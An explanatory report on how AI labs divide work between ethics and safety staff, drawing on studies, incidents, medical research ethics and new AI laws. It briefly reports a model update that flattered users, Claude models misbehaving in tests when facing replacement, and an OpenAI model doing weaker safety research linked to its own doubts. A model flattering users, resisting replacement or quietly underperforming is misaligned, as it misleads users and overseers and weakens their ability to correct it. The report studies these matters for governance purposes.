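| Embedded | Meta; Microsoft, with a central policy office; OpenAI for ethics | Specialists or their duties spread across product and research teams |

Later events at each company are a poor guide to how well its arrangement worked, because companies tend to reorganize when much else is changing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion, competing with Anthropic for revenue, and dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. Executives with no role in safety were also leaving, including the heads of the Sora video app, the science division and enterprise sales, who had all announced their departures since April (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI's next models are less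 safe, the cause might be the merger, faster releases, the loss of experienced people, or the models' greater abilities.

The same caution applies to Microsoft, which cut its ethicists during a mass layoff and a rush to launch products. Twitter and Amazon cut ethics staff in the same few months, so these decisions may reflect the economy in 2022 and 2023 more than whether embedding works.

The break-ins of 2026 also weaken the case for a simple link between a lab's structure and its safety. According to CTech, reports of similar behavior by models from Anthropic and Meta soon followed. Anthropic had kept specialized safety groups, Meta had dispersed its Responsible AI team years earlier, and OpenAI had just merged its reporting lines.

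## Which problems fall between ethics and safety staff in AI?

Flattering chatbots, experiments on users and the possible moral status of models all raise questions for both ethics and safety staff, so each group can reasonably assume that the other is handling them. Researchers in the two fields seldom work together, which probably makes such gaps more likely. But in interviews, company staff complain mainly about product teams, deadlines and their own lack of authority.

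### How far apart the research fields are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored authors the same way. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

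In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people from the same camp. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many links separated one author from another. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana and Carla are two links apart. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random.

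| Maximum number of links | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The separation is real but weaker than it appears from the 83.1% figure. An ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety author than of another ethics author, so part of the distance comes from ethics authors being loosely connected to each other. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, but this is little evidence that the connection is unusually fragile, because the figure would be 53% if authors were labeled ethics or safety at random.

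The labels are also rough. The study used a language model only to filter papers, then assigned them to camps by keyword. "Honesty" and "validation" were safety terms, while "transparency" and "copyright" were ethics terms, so a safety paper that mentioned transparency would count as mixed. About half of the authors in the network matched terms from both lists. The study also left out journals, preprints and company reports, although AI labs publish much of their safety work outside conferences.

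Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of 3,555 papers included preprints from safety labs and examined the papers' content rather than their authorship. It describes four ways authors handle the divide between ethics and safety. In radical confrontation, they attack the other field's priorities or legitimacy. In disengagement, they ignore its arguments. In compartmentalized coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but leave it to deal with them. In critical bridging, they work on a common problem while being open about where they disagree. Almost all the papers showed disengagement. Of the 163 that did not, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Confrontation was rare in both fields but more common in ethics papers (1.5%) than in safety papers (0.3%).

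When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with their language model's classifications. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is not an independent check. Some of the 163 papers may be in the wrong category, but only very large errors would change the overall picture.

The two fields nevertheless share many problems. Researchers in both study transparency, governance, how people misuse models, and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They also try to teach models human values, and the bridging papers concentrate on this. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that disengage. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack.

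Solutions in one field can cause problems in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. A safety team could therefore meet its target for reducing abusive text while creating unfairness that it never measures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that problems like this get missed when one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment.

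Neither study shows how ethics and safety staff in the same company work together. Colleagues can argue about a launch every week without writing a paper together, and many never publish. Co-authorship also depends on academic departments, funding and conferences, which matter much less to a product team. To learn what happens inside companies, researchers have to ask the people who work there.

### Staff who have to persuade

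*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers had approached more than 150. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, and those who agreed may have had more grievances than most.

Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, who rarely had the authority to require changes and so relied on tact and personal contacts. One of them avoided words such as "fairness" and told engineers, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Product managers, who controlled the time and money, often consulted ethics staff only when a launch was close and any major change would delay it.

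Companies also rewarded employees for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethical problems were hard to express in those terms. When ethics staff recommended tools for checking whether a model treated groups fairly, engineers asked what score counted as a pass, and often there was no clear answer. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing its platform down, but never saw evidence that strong.

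Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The same intern's team had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee had started the ethics work at a previous company and left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it.

Safety testers report some of the same problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) or closely related work. They worked for technology companies, universities or independent testing firms, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that organizations resisted the testers' work and were slow to change. They also found that testers paid too little attention to how particular groups use a product, so subtle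 risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The testers belonged to the safety function, but they lacked, in part, the ethicist's habit of asking who will be affected.

Better procedures do not help if employees see no reason to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied one technology organization that wanted all its staff to follow "responsible AI" (RAI) procedures. The study was meant to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audits, but it found that the more urgent problem was that practitioners felt the procedures had little to do with them and resisted using them.

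*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found some progress, as studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs and routine fairness tests, and some employers now include good record-keeping in performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies, both older and recent, report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Startups seem to have more trouble with this than large companies.

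These findings come mostly from the staff involved. According to Deng and colleagues, 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People whose job is to raise concerns will notice when others ignore them, and interviews seldom show whether a concern was sound or worth the delay. But the complaints are similar across many companies and several countries, so they probably don't come only from a few frustrated people.

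The studies show little evidence that ethics and safety staff obstruct each other, although few researchers seem to have asked about it directly. Both groups say they lack time, staff and authority, and merging them would not by itself give them authority.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

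OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

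OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good, but none measured flattery |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
| Trial on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions in a trial than to the doubts of experts on its Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. It later called this the wrong decision. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article, adds that, according to four employees, users in the trial were more likely to come back every day.

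Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned the company. The Decoder, summarizing the same investigation, writes that the team found the model too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If OpenAI is right, its managers had to weigh vague unease against encouraging figures, a harder decision than in The Decoder's account. In either case, the testers could advise against the release but could not block it.

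It is unclear whether ethics or safety staff should have been responsible for this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics. The two can be hard to separate in a real conversation, because a lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with them. Safety staff could measure how often the model endorses a false belief. Ethics staff would be better placed to ask whether the company should train a chatbot on users' approval at all, and whether more daily visits are a good sign when some visitors are becoming dependent.

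OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The gap was partly between research and product launches, so merging ethics with safety might not have closed it. OpenAI's tests for blocking a launch were also too narrow. They mostly covered people trying to do harm, but in this case the user wanted company or advice and the model gave answers meant to please.

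There had been earlier signs. In March 2025, before the update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). In late 2023, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held discussions with 30 American technology workers for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025). The workers could name many dangers of chatbots that seem human, but disagreed about what "humanlike" meant and had little guidance on what to do. Only a few trained models, so their views are better evidence about the industry in general than about AI labs.

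After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced tests for emotional reliance. The company thus responded by widening its safety function. This should catch flattery like that seen in April, but it may do less about the ordinary conversations in which dependence probably develops. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests of how AI handles mental health have concentrated on emergencies.

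### Product tests that are also experiments on people

The small trial of the flattering model was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Technology companies run these tests constantly, usually without telling users. Many are trivial, such as trying two colors for a button, but some could affect how people feel.

The best-known example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others fewer posts containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves,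 but the difference was only about one word in a thousand.

Many users were furious to learn that Facebook had tried to influence their emotions without asking. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's data policy. The ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, did not review the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had run it and Hancock had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal research rules. The journal later published a statement of concern that users had not properly consented or had a chance to opt out.

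Safety reviewers and ethics reviewers would each have missed something the other group was likely to notice. Safety reviewers might well have approved the experiment because the expected effect on any one person was tiny. But an average can hide a larger effect on a few people, and a count of positive words would not show whether someone already depressed got worse. Ethics reviewers would have asked first about consent, and perhaps about whether to exclude children.

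The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook's ordinary algorithm already determined which posts people saw, and nobody knew whether this selection was good for them. If a company may impose either version on everyone, it seems odd to object when it tries both and measures the difference. This is a good argument for running tests but a weaker one for keeping them secret, since Facebook could at least have told the participants afterwards.

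In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process that would give closer scrutiny to studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal subjects, such as emotions. A panel of senior researchers would review these studies with engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff. Together they had kinds of expertise that a separate ethics or safety team might have lacked. But the members all worked for Facebook, and outsiders could not check their decisions.

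A review that depends on a study's subject would probably have missed OpenAI's 2025 test. OpenAI was testing a general update, not studying flattery or emotions, so a product manager could honestly have called the test routine. As with the Keystone checklist, the test's purpose would have determined whether it was reviewed, regardless of its effect on people.

Most product tests don't need ethics review, and sending them all to ethicists would soon overwhelm the ethicists. Picking out the few that do is difficult, and the job can easily fall to the team that wants to launch the product. Safety staff could require a test to stop if certain signs of harm appear, but only if the company measures those signs. OpenAI's trial tracked ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which can look excellent while a user is becoming dependent. Ethics staff could decide whom to exclude from a test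 and what to tell the participants.

OpenAI has said it will sometimes add a trial stage for users who opt in. This partly addresses consent, but it might be a worse way to find harm, because the people most likely to suffer from a change may not volunteer.

### The moral status of models

People usually treat model welfare as an ethics question. Roytburg and Miller, for example, listed the moral status of AI under ethics in their instructions to their language model. But what a lab does about model welfare will often affect its safety work.

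A welfare measure may sometimes make models safer. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A model that expects its weights to be kept may have less reason to resist replacement. The promise costs Anthropic little, but it is hard to tell whether it changes how any model behaves.

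Other safety practices would be troubling if models had interests. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) point out that safety researchers restrict, deceive, monitor and alter models in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if done to people. They conclude that the tension is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare.

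Deception may be the hardest testing practice to give up. Testers sometimes have to mislead a model to learn how it would behave unobserved. If staff responsible for model welfare banned such tests, the company might release a dangerous model. But safety staff who never considered model welfare might be mistreating something that matters morally, perhaps in millions of conversations. Nobody knows how likely that is. A reasonable compromise for now would be to keep the deceptive tests that reveal serious dangers and drop those that add little. That requires people who understand the tests to talk to people who take the moral question seriously.

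The two groups could also make each other's evidence less reliable. A model learns to talk about feelings from human writing, so its claim to be distressed may not be evidence that it is. Safety staff might reasonably want to train such claims away, since a model could use them to manipulate people. But if the model did have something like distress, that training would remove one of the few signs of it. Rewarding a model for expressing distress would make its claims just as misleading.

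Anthropic had to reconcile a model's possible interests with a user's safety when it let some Claude models end conversations with abusive users. It instructed the models not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A team that considered only the model's welfare could have left out that exception.

A model's apparent values can also affect the safety work it does for a lab. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research, and that the drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Safety staff need to detect such drops, particularly if the model does not mention them. Somebody also has to judge whether the doubts were reasonable, because a model trained to ignore all its doubts might help with research it ought to refuse.

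## Where does the comparison with medicine hold, and where does it fail?

A university cannot legally start a study covered by the federal research rules if its ethics board has rejected it. An AI lab's executives can usually launch a product whatever their reviewers advise, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. Labs also differ from hospitals in whom they can harm, how often their products change and whom their reviewers work for.

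### Who can overrule the reviewers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* bars officials from overruling an ethics board's refusal. eCFR's *Review by institution* contains the same rule in the FDA's regulations, so it also binds a drug company that takes no government money.

The rule protects little more than the board's decision, since the university generally still chooses the members, employs most of them and sets the board's budget. But a researcher in a hurry has to persuade the board, because the university cannot overrule a refusal.

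AI labs have no equivalent of medicine's separate ethics boards, which have legal power. At OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, senior executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, sometimes with a board that can intervene. A lab could give its ethicists a veto, but the executives who granted it could usually take it away. We can therefore learn little about separate ethics teams from medicine's boards, because a team inside a lab would be separate without having that legal power.

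Safety boards are a closer match because, like a lab's safety staff, they only advise. However, board members have other jobs, so they risk little by giving unwelcome advice, while a lab's safety staff advise the people who decide their pay. A sponsor that ignores a board's warning may also have to answer to the FDA, which can halt a trial.

### What the law now asks of labs

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose a "systemic risk". This means large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies may show that they meet the law by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

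The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is unusually specific about internal organization. It divides the management of systemic risk into four jobs, and regulators will presume that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it fills them roughly like this:

| Job | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages the risks | A board committee or an independent body |
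| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing the risks and checking how the company handles them | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether these measures are adequate | A head of internal audit, for example |

Under the code, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development, except at smaller companies. Since OpenAI's 2026 reorganization, its safety teams report to a vice president of research and safety, who could own the risks but could not be the only executive monitoring them. OpenAI could give the monitoring to someone else, or try to convince regulators that its own arrangement works equally well.

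Companies that follow the code also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code separates safety monitoring from product development, but it does not separate safety from ethics, and some of its duties need both. For example, a company must report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Safety staff may see the conversation first, but somebody has to recognize dependence or manipulation as harm before anyone will report it.

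California's law leaves companies more freedom. Under *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews those risks before a release, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance practices ensure staff follow the rules. Almost any organizational structure would meet these requirements if the company described it honestly.

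But the company must then obey its own framework. If a lab's framework gave the safety team a veto, executives who overruled the team would expose the company to a fine of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, so the embarrassment might matter more than the money. The company could also remove the veto, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

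The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon of mass destruction, an AI acting criminally without supervision, or an AI escaping control. A chatbot that worsened the depression of a thousand users in separate conversations would not qualify.

The same law protects employees who report such dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ethicist who studies fairness or emotional dependence would probably not qualify. Joining a merged team might bring that ethicist under the law, but the law would still protect only warnings about catastrophic risk or violations of the act. Other California laws protect employees who report lawbreaking more generally, but much of what worries ethicists is legal.

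Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who supervise the employee or can investigate the problem. That list does not include METR, the outside evaluator involved in one of OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York is stricter about reporting. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California,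 and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Illinois has a law that takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws let governments see how a lab handles catastrophic risk, but California's, at least, gives no reviewer a veto and largely leaves out the ethics function.

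### Harms the ethics board must leave out

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal rules bars ethics boards from counting the long-range effects of a study's findings, and a lab that copied the ethics board exactly would copy that rule too. A board reviewing a study of hiring software would ask whether the volunteers' data were secure, but would not count the risk that employers might later use the software to turn away disabled applicants.

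There is a good argument for this restriction. Without it, board members could block a study of immigration because they disliked what politicians might do with the results. The argument is weaker for an AI lab, which sells products based on its research and so controls many of the effects itself.

Much AI research never reaches an ethics board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that many boards consider a study of an algorithm, rather than of people, to be outside their remit. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises the US health secretary, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce the risks to people outside a study whom the research may endanger. That would cover the risk that a relative catches an experimental virus from a patient, but not a change in how employers hire.

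### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford University set up a panel to consider the risks to society that ethics boards leave out. The panel's power comes from grant funding. Researchers applying for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) must describe the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will address them.

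HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, passes some, and asks the researchers behind others to respond. HAI makes the final decision, so the panel can only recommend refusing a grant, but researchers get no money until the review is over.

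In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to work with experts on educational equity and to test the software with diverse groups.

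A project on detecting stress at work had a less convincing outcome. The panel worried that employers would use the sensors to spy on their staff, and the researchers promised to explain in all their papers why the privacy features mattered. The panel accepted this promise, although it would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and 58% of those who answered said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made, including one who had reorganized the whole project around privacy.

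The survey had no baseline, and a third of the projects did not answer. A few researchers had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been more interested in ethics than most. The panel's written comments are better evidence. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned. This shows that an outside reader often noticed something new, though not that the projects caused less harm.

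By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, so at least 41% raised both. Ethics staff typically focus on bias and safety staff on misuse, but the Stanford panel considered both issues together, much as a merged team would.

For example, one group wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized while writing its statement that the tool could also help someone design poisons. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for more advice. The panel then began developing a framework to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

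A lab could use the same method by requiring review before researchers get something they need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might do this with permission to hire staff or interns. At an AI lab, access to computing power would probably work better. But a lab's managers may be under more pressure than a grant committee to release the resources before the review is finished. A review at the start of a project cannot replace safety tests, because there is no model to test yet.

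### Patients, users and everyone else

The patients in CAST, the heart drug trial, agreed to take part and could leave, whereas chatbot users accept terms that few of them read. The chatbot may also affect people who have never used it, such as hospital patients if a criminal uses it to attack the hospital's computers. They cannot consent to the risk or withdraw from it. Consent therefore does less to justify a lab's decisions than a trial's, and the lab's ethicists have to find other grounds for exposing people to risk, such as large benefits or public support.

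A lab can learn from more people than a medical trial can. Suppose a change to a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no cases, while a test with a million users should produce about 100. But the lab has to recognize those cases. CAST's staff could ask the clinics which patients had died, whereas a chatbot company mostly sees conversations, and a user whose health gets worse may stop writing.

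Trials also end. The researchers write a plan, ask the ethics board before changing it, and know roughly how much data they will collect, so the safety board can decide in advance what results would stop the trial. A chatbot, by contrast, may change every few weeks for years. If a lab released weekly updates and compared each with the previous version, using new data and the usual 5% significance threshold, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if every update were harmless. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real problems.

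Ethical judgments can also go out of date. A lab might approve a chatbot as a homework helper, then add a memory and a friendlier voice, until some teenagers treat it as their closest friend. Even for ordinary research, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that reviewers should also look back at what happened after they gave approval. The case for looking back is stronger for a product that keeps changing.

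Hospital care may be a better comparison than a drug trial for a lab's work on its products, because both continue with no end date and staff keep changing how they are done. Hospitals have people who routinely look for trends in errors and infections. Their example favors giving a lab's reviewers regular contact with product teams, though reviewers who work closely with a team may become less willing to criticize it.

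### Secrecy

The main practical reason for keeping a medical trial's results from the ethics board is that they might leak to the trial's doctors. That reason mostly does not apply to AI labs, where ethicists can usually read safety results without spoiling the test.

Labs have more reason than medicine does to keep some information from developers, who could train a model to pass a test they had already seen. A few results, such as a model's instructions for making a biological weapon, should stay within a small group, but that group could include an ethicist. So although the need for secrecy is a reason to keep some testers apart from developers, it is a poor reason to keep them apart from ethicists.

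### Professions and employers

A doctor whose employer wants to hide a patient's death has professional duties that the employer cannot waive, and can lose their medical license for ignoring them. Bernstein and colleagues point out that computing has no comparable system of professional accountability, even though one review found 63 sets of principles for ethical AI. An engineer who refuses to hide a test result can cite conscience, company policy and perhaps the law, but has no licensing board to appeal to.

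This difference is easy to exaggerate. Paolo Macchiarini performed the windpipe operations despite his medical training, and few hospital ethics consultants have a degree or fellowship in bioethics. Being employed by someone other than the organization they oversee may matter more than belonging to a profession. Most members of a trial's safety board can displease the sponsor without losing their jobs, while OpenAI's safety researchers can't be sure of keeping theirs if they displease OpenAI.

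Even Stanford's panelists, who have secure academic jobs, write their first comments anonymously to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. A lab that wanted frank reviews could bring in outsiders or make its own reviewers harder to fire. The EU code lists a ban on retaliation against people who take their concerns to the authorities, but only as an example of a healthy culture.

### Do ethics boards prevent harm?

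Nobody knows how much harm ethics boards prevent. The US government oversees about 2,300 of them, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At those rates, the two agencies would need about 17 years to visit every board once.

These inspections check only whether boards follow the rules. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect participants, partly because no validated measures exist. A board's effect is also hard to separate from that of everyone else who is supposed to protect participants.

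Ethics boards may still be useful. Some researchers probably abandon a dangerous idea because they expect the board to reject it, and others make a study safer after the board asks questions. The injuries prevented in these ways go unrecorded. Jesse Gelsinger and Ellen Roche died in studies that ethics boards had approved, so boards can miss serious dangers, but we can't infer from two deaths how many others boards prevented.

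Independent boards, which do not belong to the institutions running or sponsoring the research, reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Their number fell over the same period, partly because private equity firms invested in the business and boards merged. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

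GAO recommended that officials look for ways to measure how well ethics boards work, such as sending boards mock proposals, having boards audit one another, or surveying participants. SACHRP (2023) approved a response in October, and officials consulted other agencies, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in its June 2024 update. University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, a page by researchers studying the boards' effectiveness, calls such research "long overdue".

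AI labs that set up similar reviews could start collecting evidence earlier. Stanford's panel already records the risks each proposal raises and the remedies researchers and panelists suggest. A lab could do the same for its launches, then check a year later which predicted harms occurred and whether there were any that nobody had predicted.

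## How would each arrangement handle a decision in an AI lab?

No lab has put the same product through several kinds of review to see which works best, so the case below and its numbers are fictional. It helps show where each arrangement would probably succeed or fail.

A lab wants to sell a voice companion. After each conversation, the software estimates the user's mood from their words and tone of voice and saves a short note, such as "low, slept badly, argued with sister". It uses these notes to adjust how it speaks next time. The product team wants to test the companion on a million adults for six weeks. If the testers use it more each week and rate it highly, the lab will offer it to everybody.

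The plan has four problems that nobody has noticed yet:

- Some adults let their children use their accounts.
- The software mistakes the flat speech of some people with Parkinson's disease for sadness.
- The companion sometimes responds badly when a user mentions self-harm.
- When a user seems low, the companion becomes slower, softer and more sympathetic. Most people like this, but a few depressed users start talking to it for hours every night and stop seeing their friends.

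The last problem is the hardest to find, because each conversation may look fine on its own.

In the fourth week of the test, a woman emails customer support. Her brother had been talking to the companion until three most mornings. He stopped going to work, and he is now in hospital after an overdose.

### Separate teams

The ethics team reads the proposal and the consent screen for the test. It tells the product team to explain the mood notes in plain language and to leave out accounts that children seem to use. The safety team gets the working software, runs thousands of test conversations, and finds the bad responses to self-harm, which the engineers fix. Either team might discover the problem with Parkinson's disease, which is both unfair and a measurement error.

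Neither team examines what happens over several weeks. The safety team tests one conversation at a time and assumes that the ethics team has considered whether the companion should remember moods at all. The ethics team did consider that question but assumed that the safety team would check for emotional harm. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists this kind of misunderstanding as one cause of gaps. A gap can also arise if nobody has the job, or if the person who has it lacks the expertise, information or time.

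The teams work side by side for three weeks. They need a fourth week because the ethics team wants the lab to delete recordings after a day, while the safety team wants to keep them for a month to look for harm. An executive settles the disagreement. In most labs, the same executive could overrule both teams and start the test anyway, though two written objections are harder to dismiss than one.

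When the email arrives, support staff send it to the safety team because somebody is in hospital. The safety team reads the man's last conversation, sees that the companion gave him a helpline number as it should, and closes the case. The ethics team would have asked why he was up until three every night, but it never sees the email. A liaison between the two teams could have passed it on, like the one a medical research network appointed between its ethics and safety boards.

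### A merged team

In a merged team, the same people read the proposal, test the software and receive the email. They can't leave questions to another team, so they are more likely to ask what the companion might do to a lonely person over a month. They need only three weeks because they can settle the argument about recordings among themselves.

The danger is that one kind of work crowds out the other. Engineers can measure the rate of bad responses to self-harm and see it fall as they work on it, but emotional dependence has no agreed measure. With a week left, the team's leader may reasonably assign everyone to the problem they know how to fix. A leader who has spent years on hacking or biological weapons may also consider dependence minor.

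A merged team gives the executive one recommendation instead of two, and the executive can still overrule it. If two of the team's nine members oppose running the test, the team may report only "approved with changes". The lab could avoid this by letting members attach a dissent.

The team would probably handle the email well, because some members would check the last conversation and others would ask about the previous month. But the same team also approved the companion, and no other team knows enough to tell them they were wrong.

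### A joint decision

In this arrangement, the two teams work separately for three weeks and each write a report. They then swap reports and spend a week agreeing on one answer. An ethicist reading the safety report notices that every test lasted a single conversation. A safety tester learns from the ethics report that the companion keeps its mood notes for as long as the account exists. When one of them asks what happens in a user's fifth week with the companion, neither team can answer.

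They agree to start with 50,000 users, count how many talk to the companion for more than three hours a day, and stop if the number passes a limit they set in advance. If the companion seriously harms one user in 10,000, the smaller group limits the damage to about five people. But the harm takes weeks to develop, so the small test has to run its full six weeks before the large one begins. Including the review, the product team waits ten weeks to reach a million users.

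When the email comes, both teams read it, because they share responsibility for the limit. They check the count, find that 60 other people use the companion in much the same way, and stop the test.

Two teams that must agree can also bargain. The safety team might drop its complaint about Parkinson's disease in return for the smaller start, and the joint answer would not mention it. The lab also has to decide whether the test can start if the teams don't agree. If it can't, a team that wants a delay can get one by refusing to sign. If it can, a team that favors the test has little reason to listen to the other. In the UK's combined review of drug trials, either body can refuse a trial on its own.

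### The embedded model

An ethicist and two safety testers join the product team while the companion is still being designed, and they see every version. One of the testers notices the problem with Parkinson's disease in the first month, when an engineer can fix it in a few days. A separate team might have found it much later, when the engineers would have had to retrain the software. The final check before the test takes less than a week.

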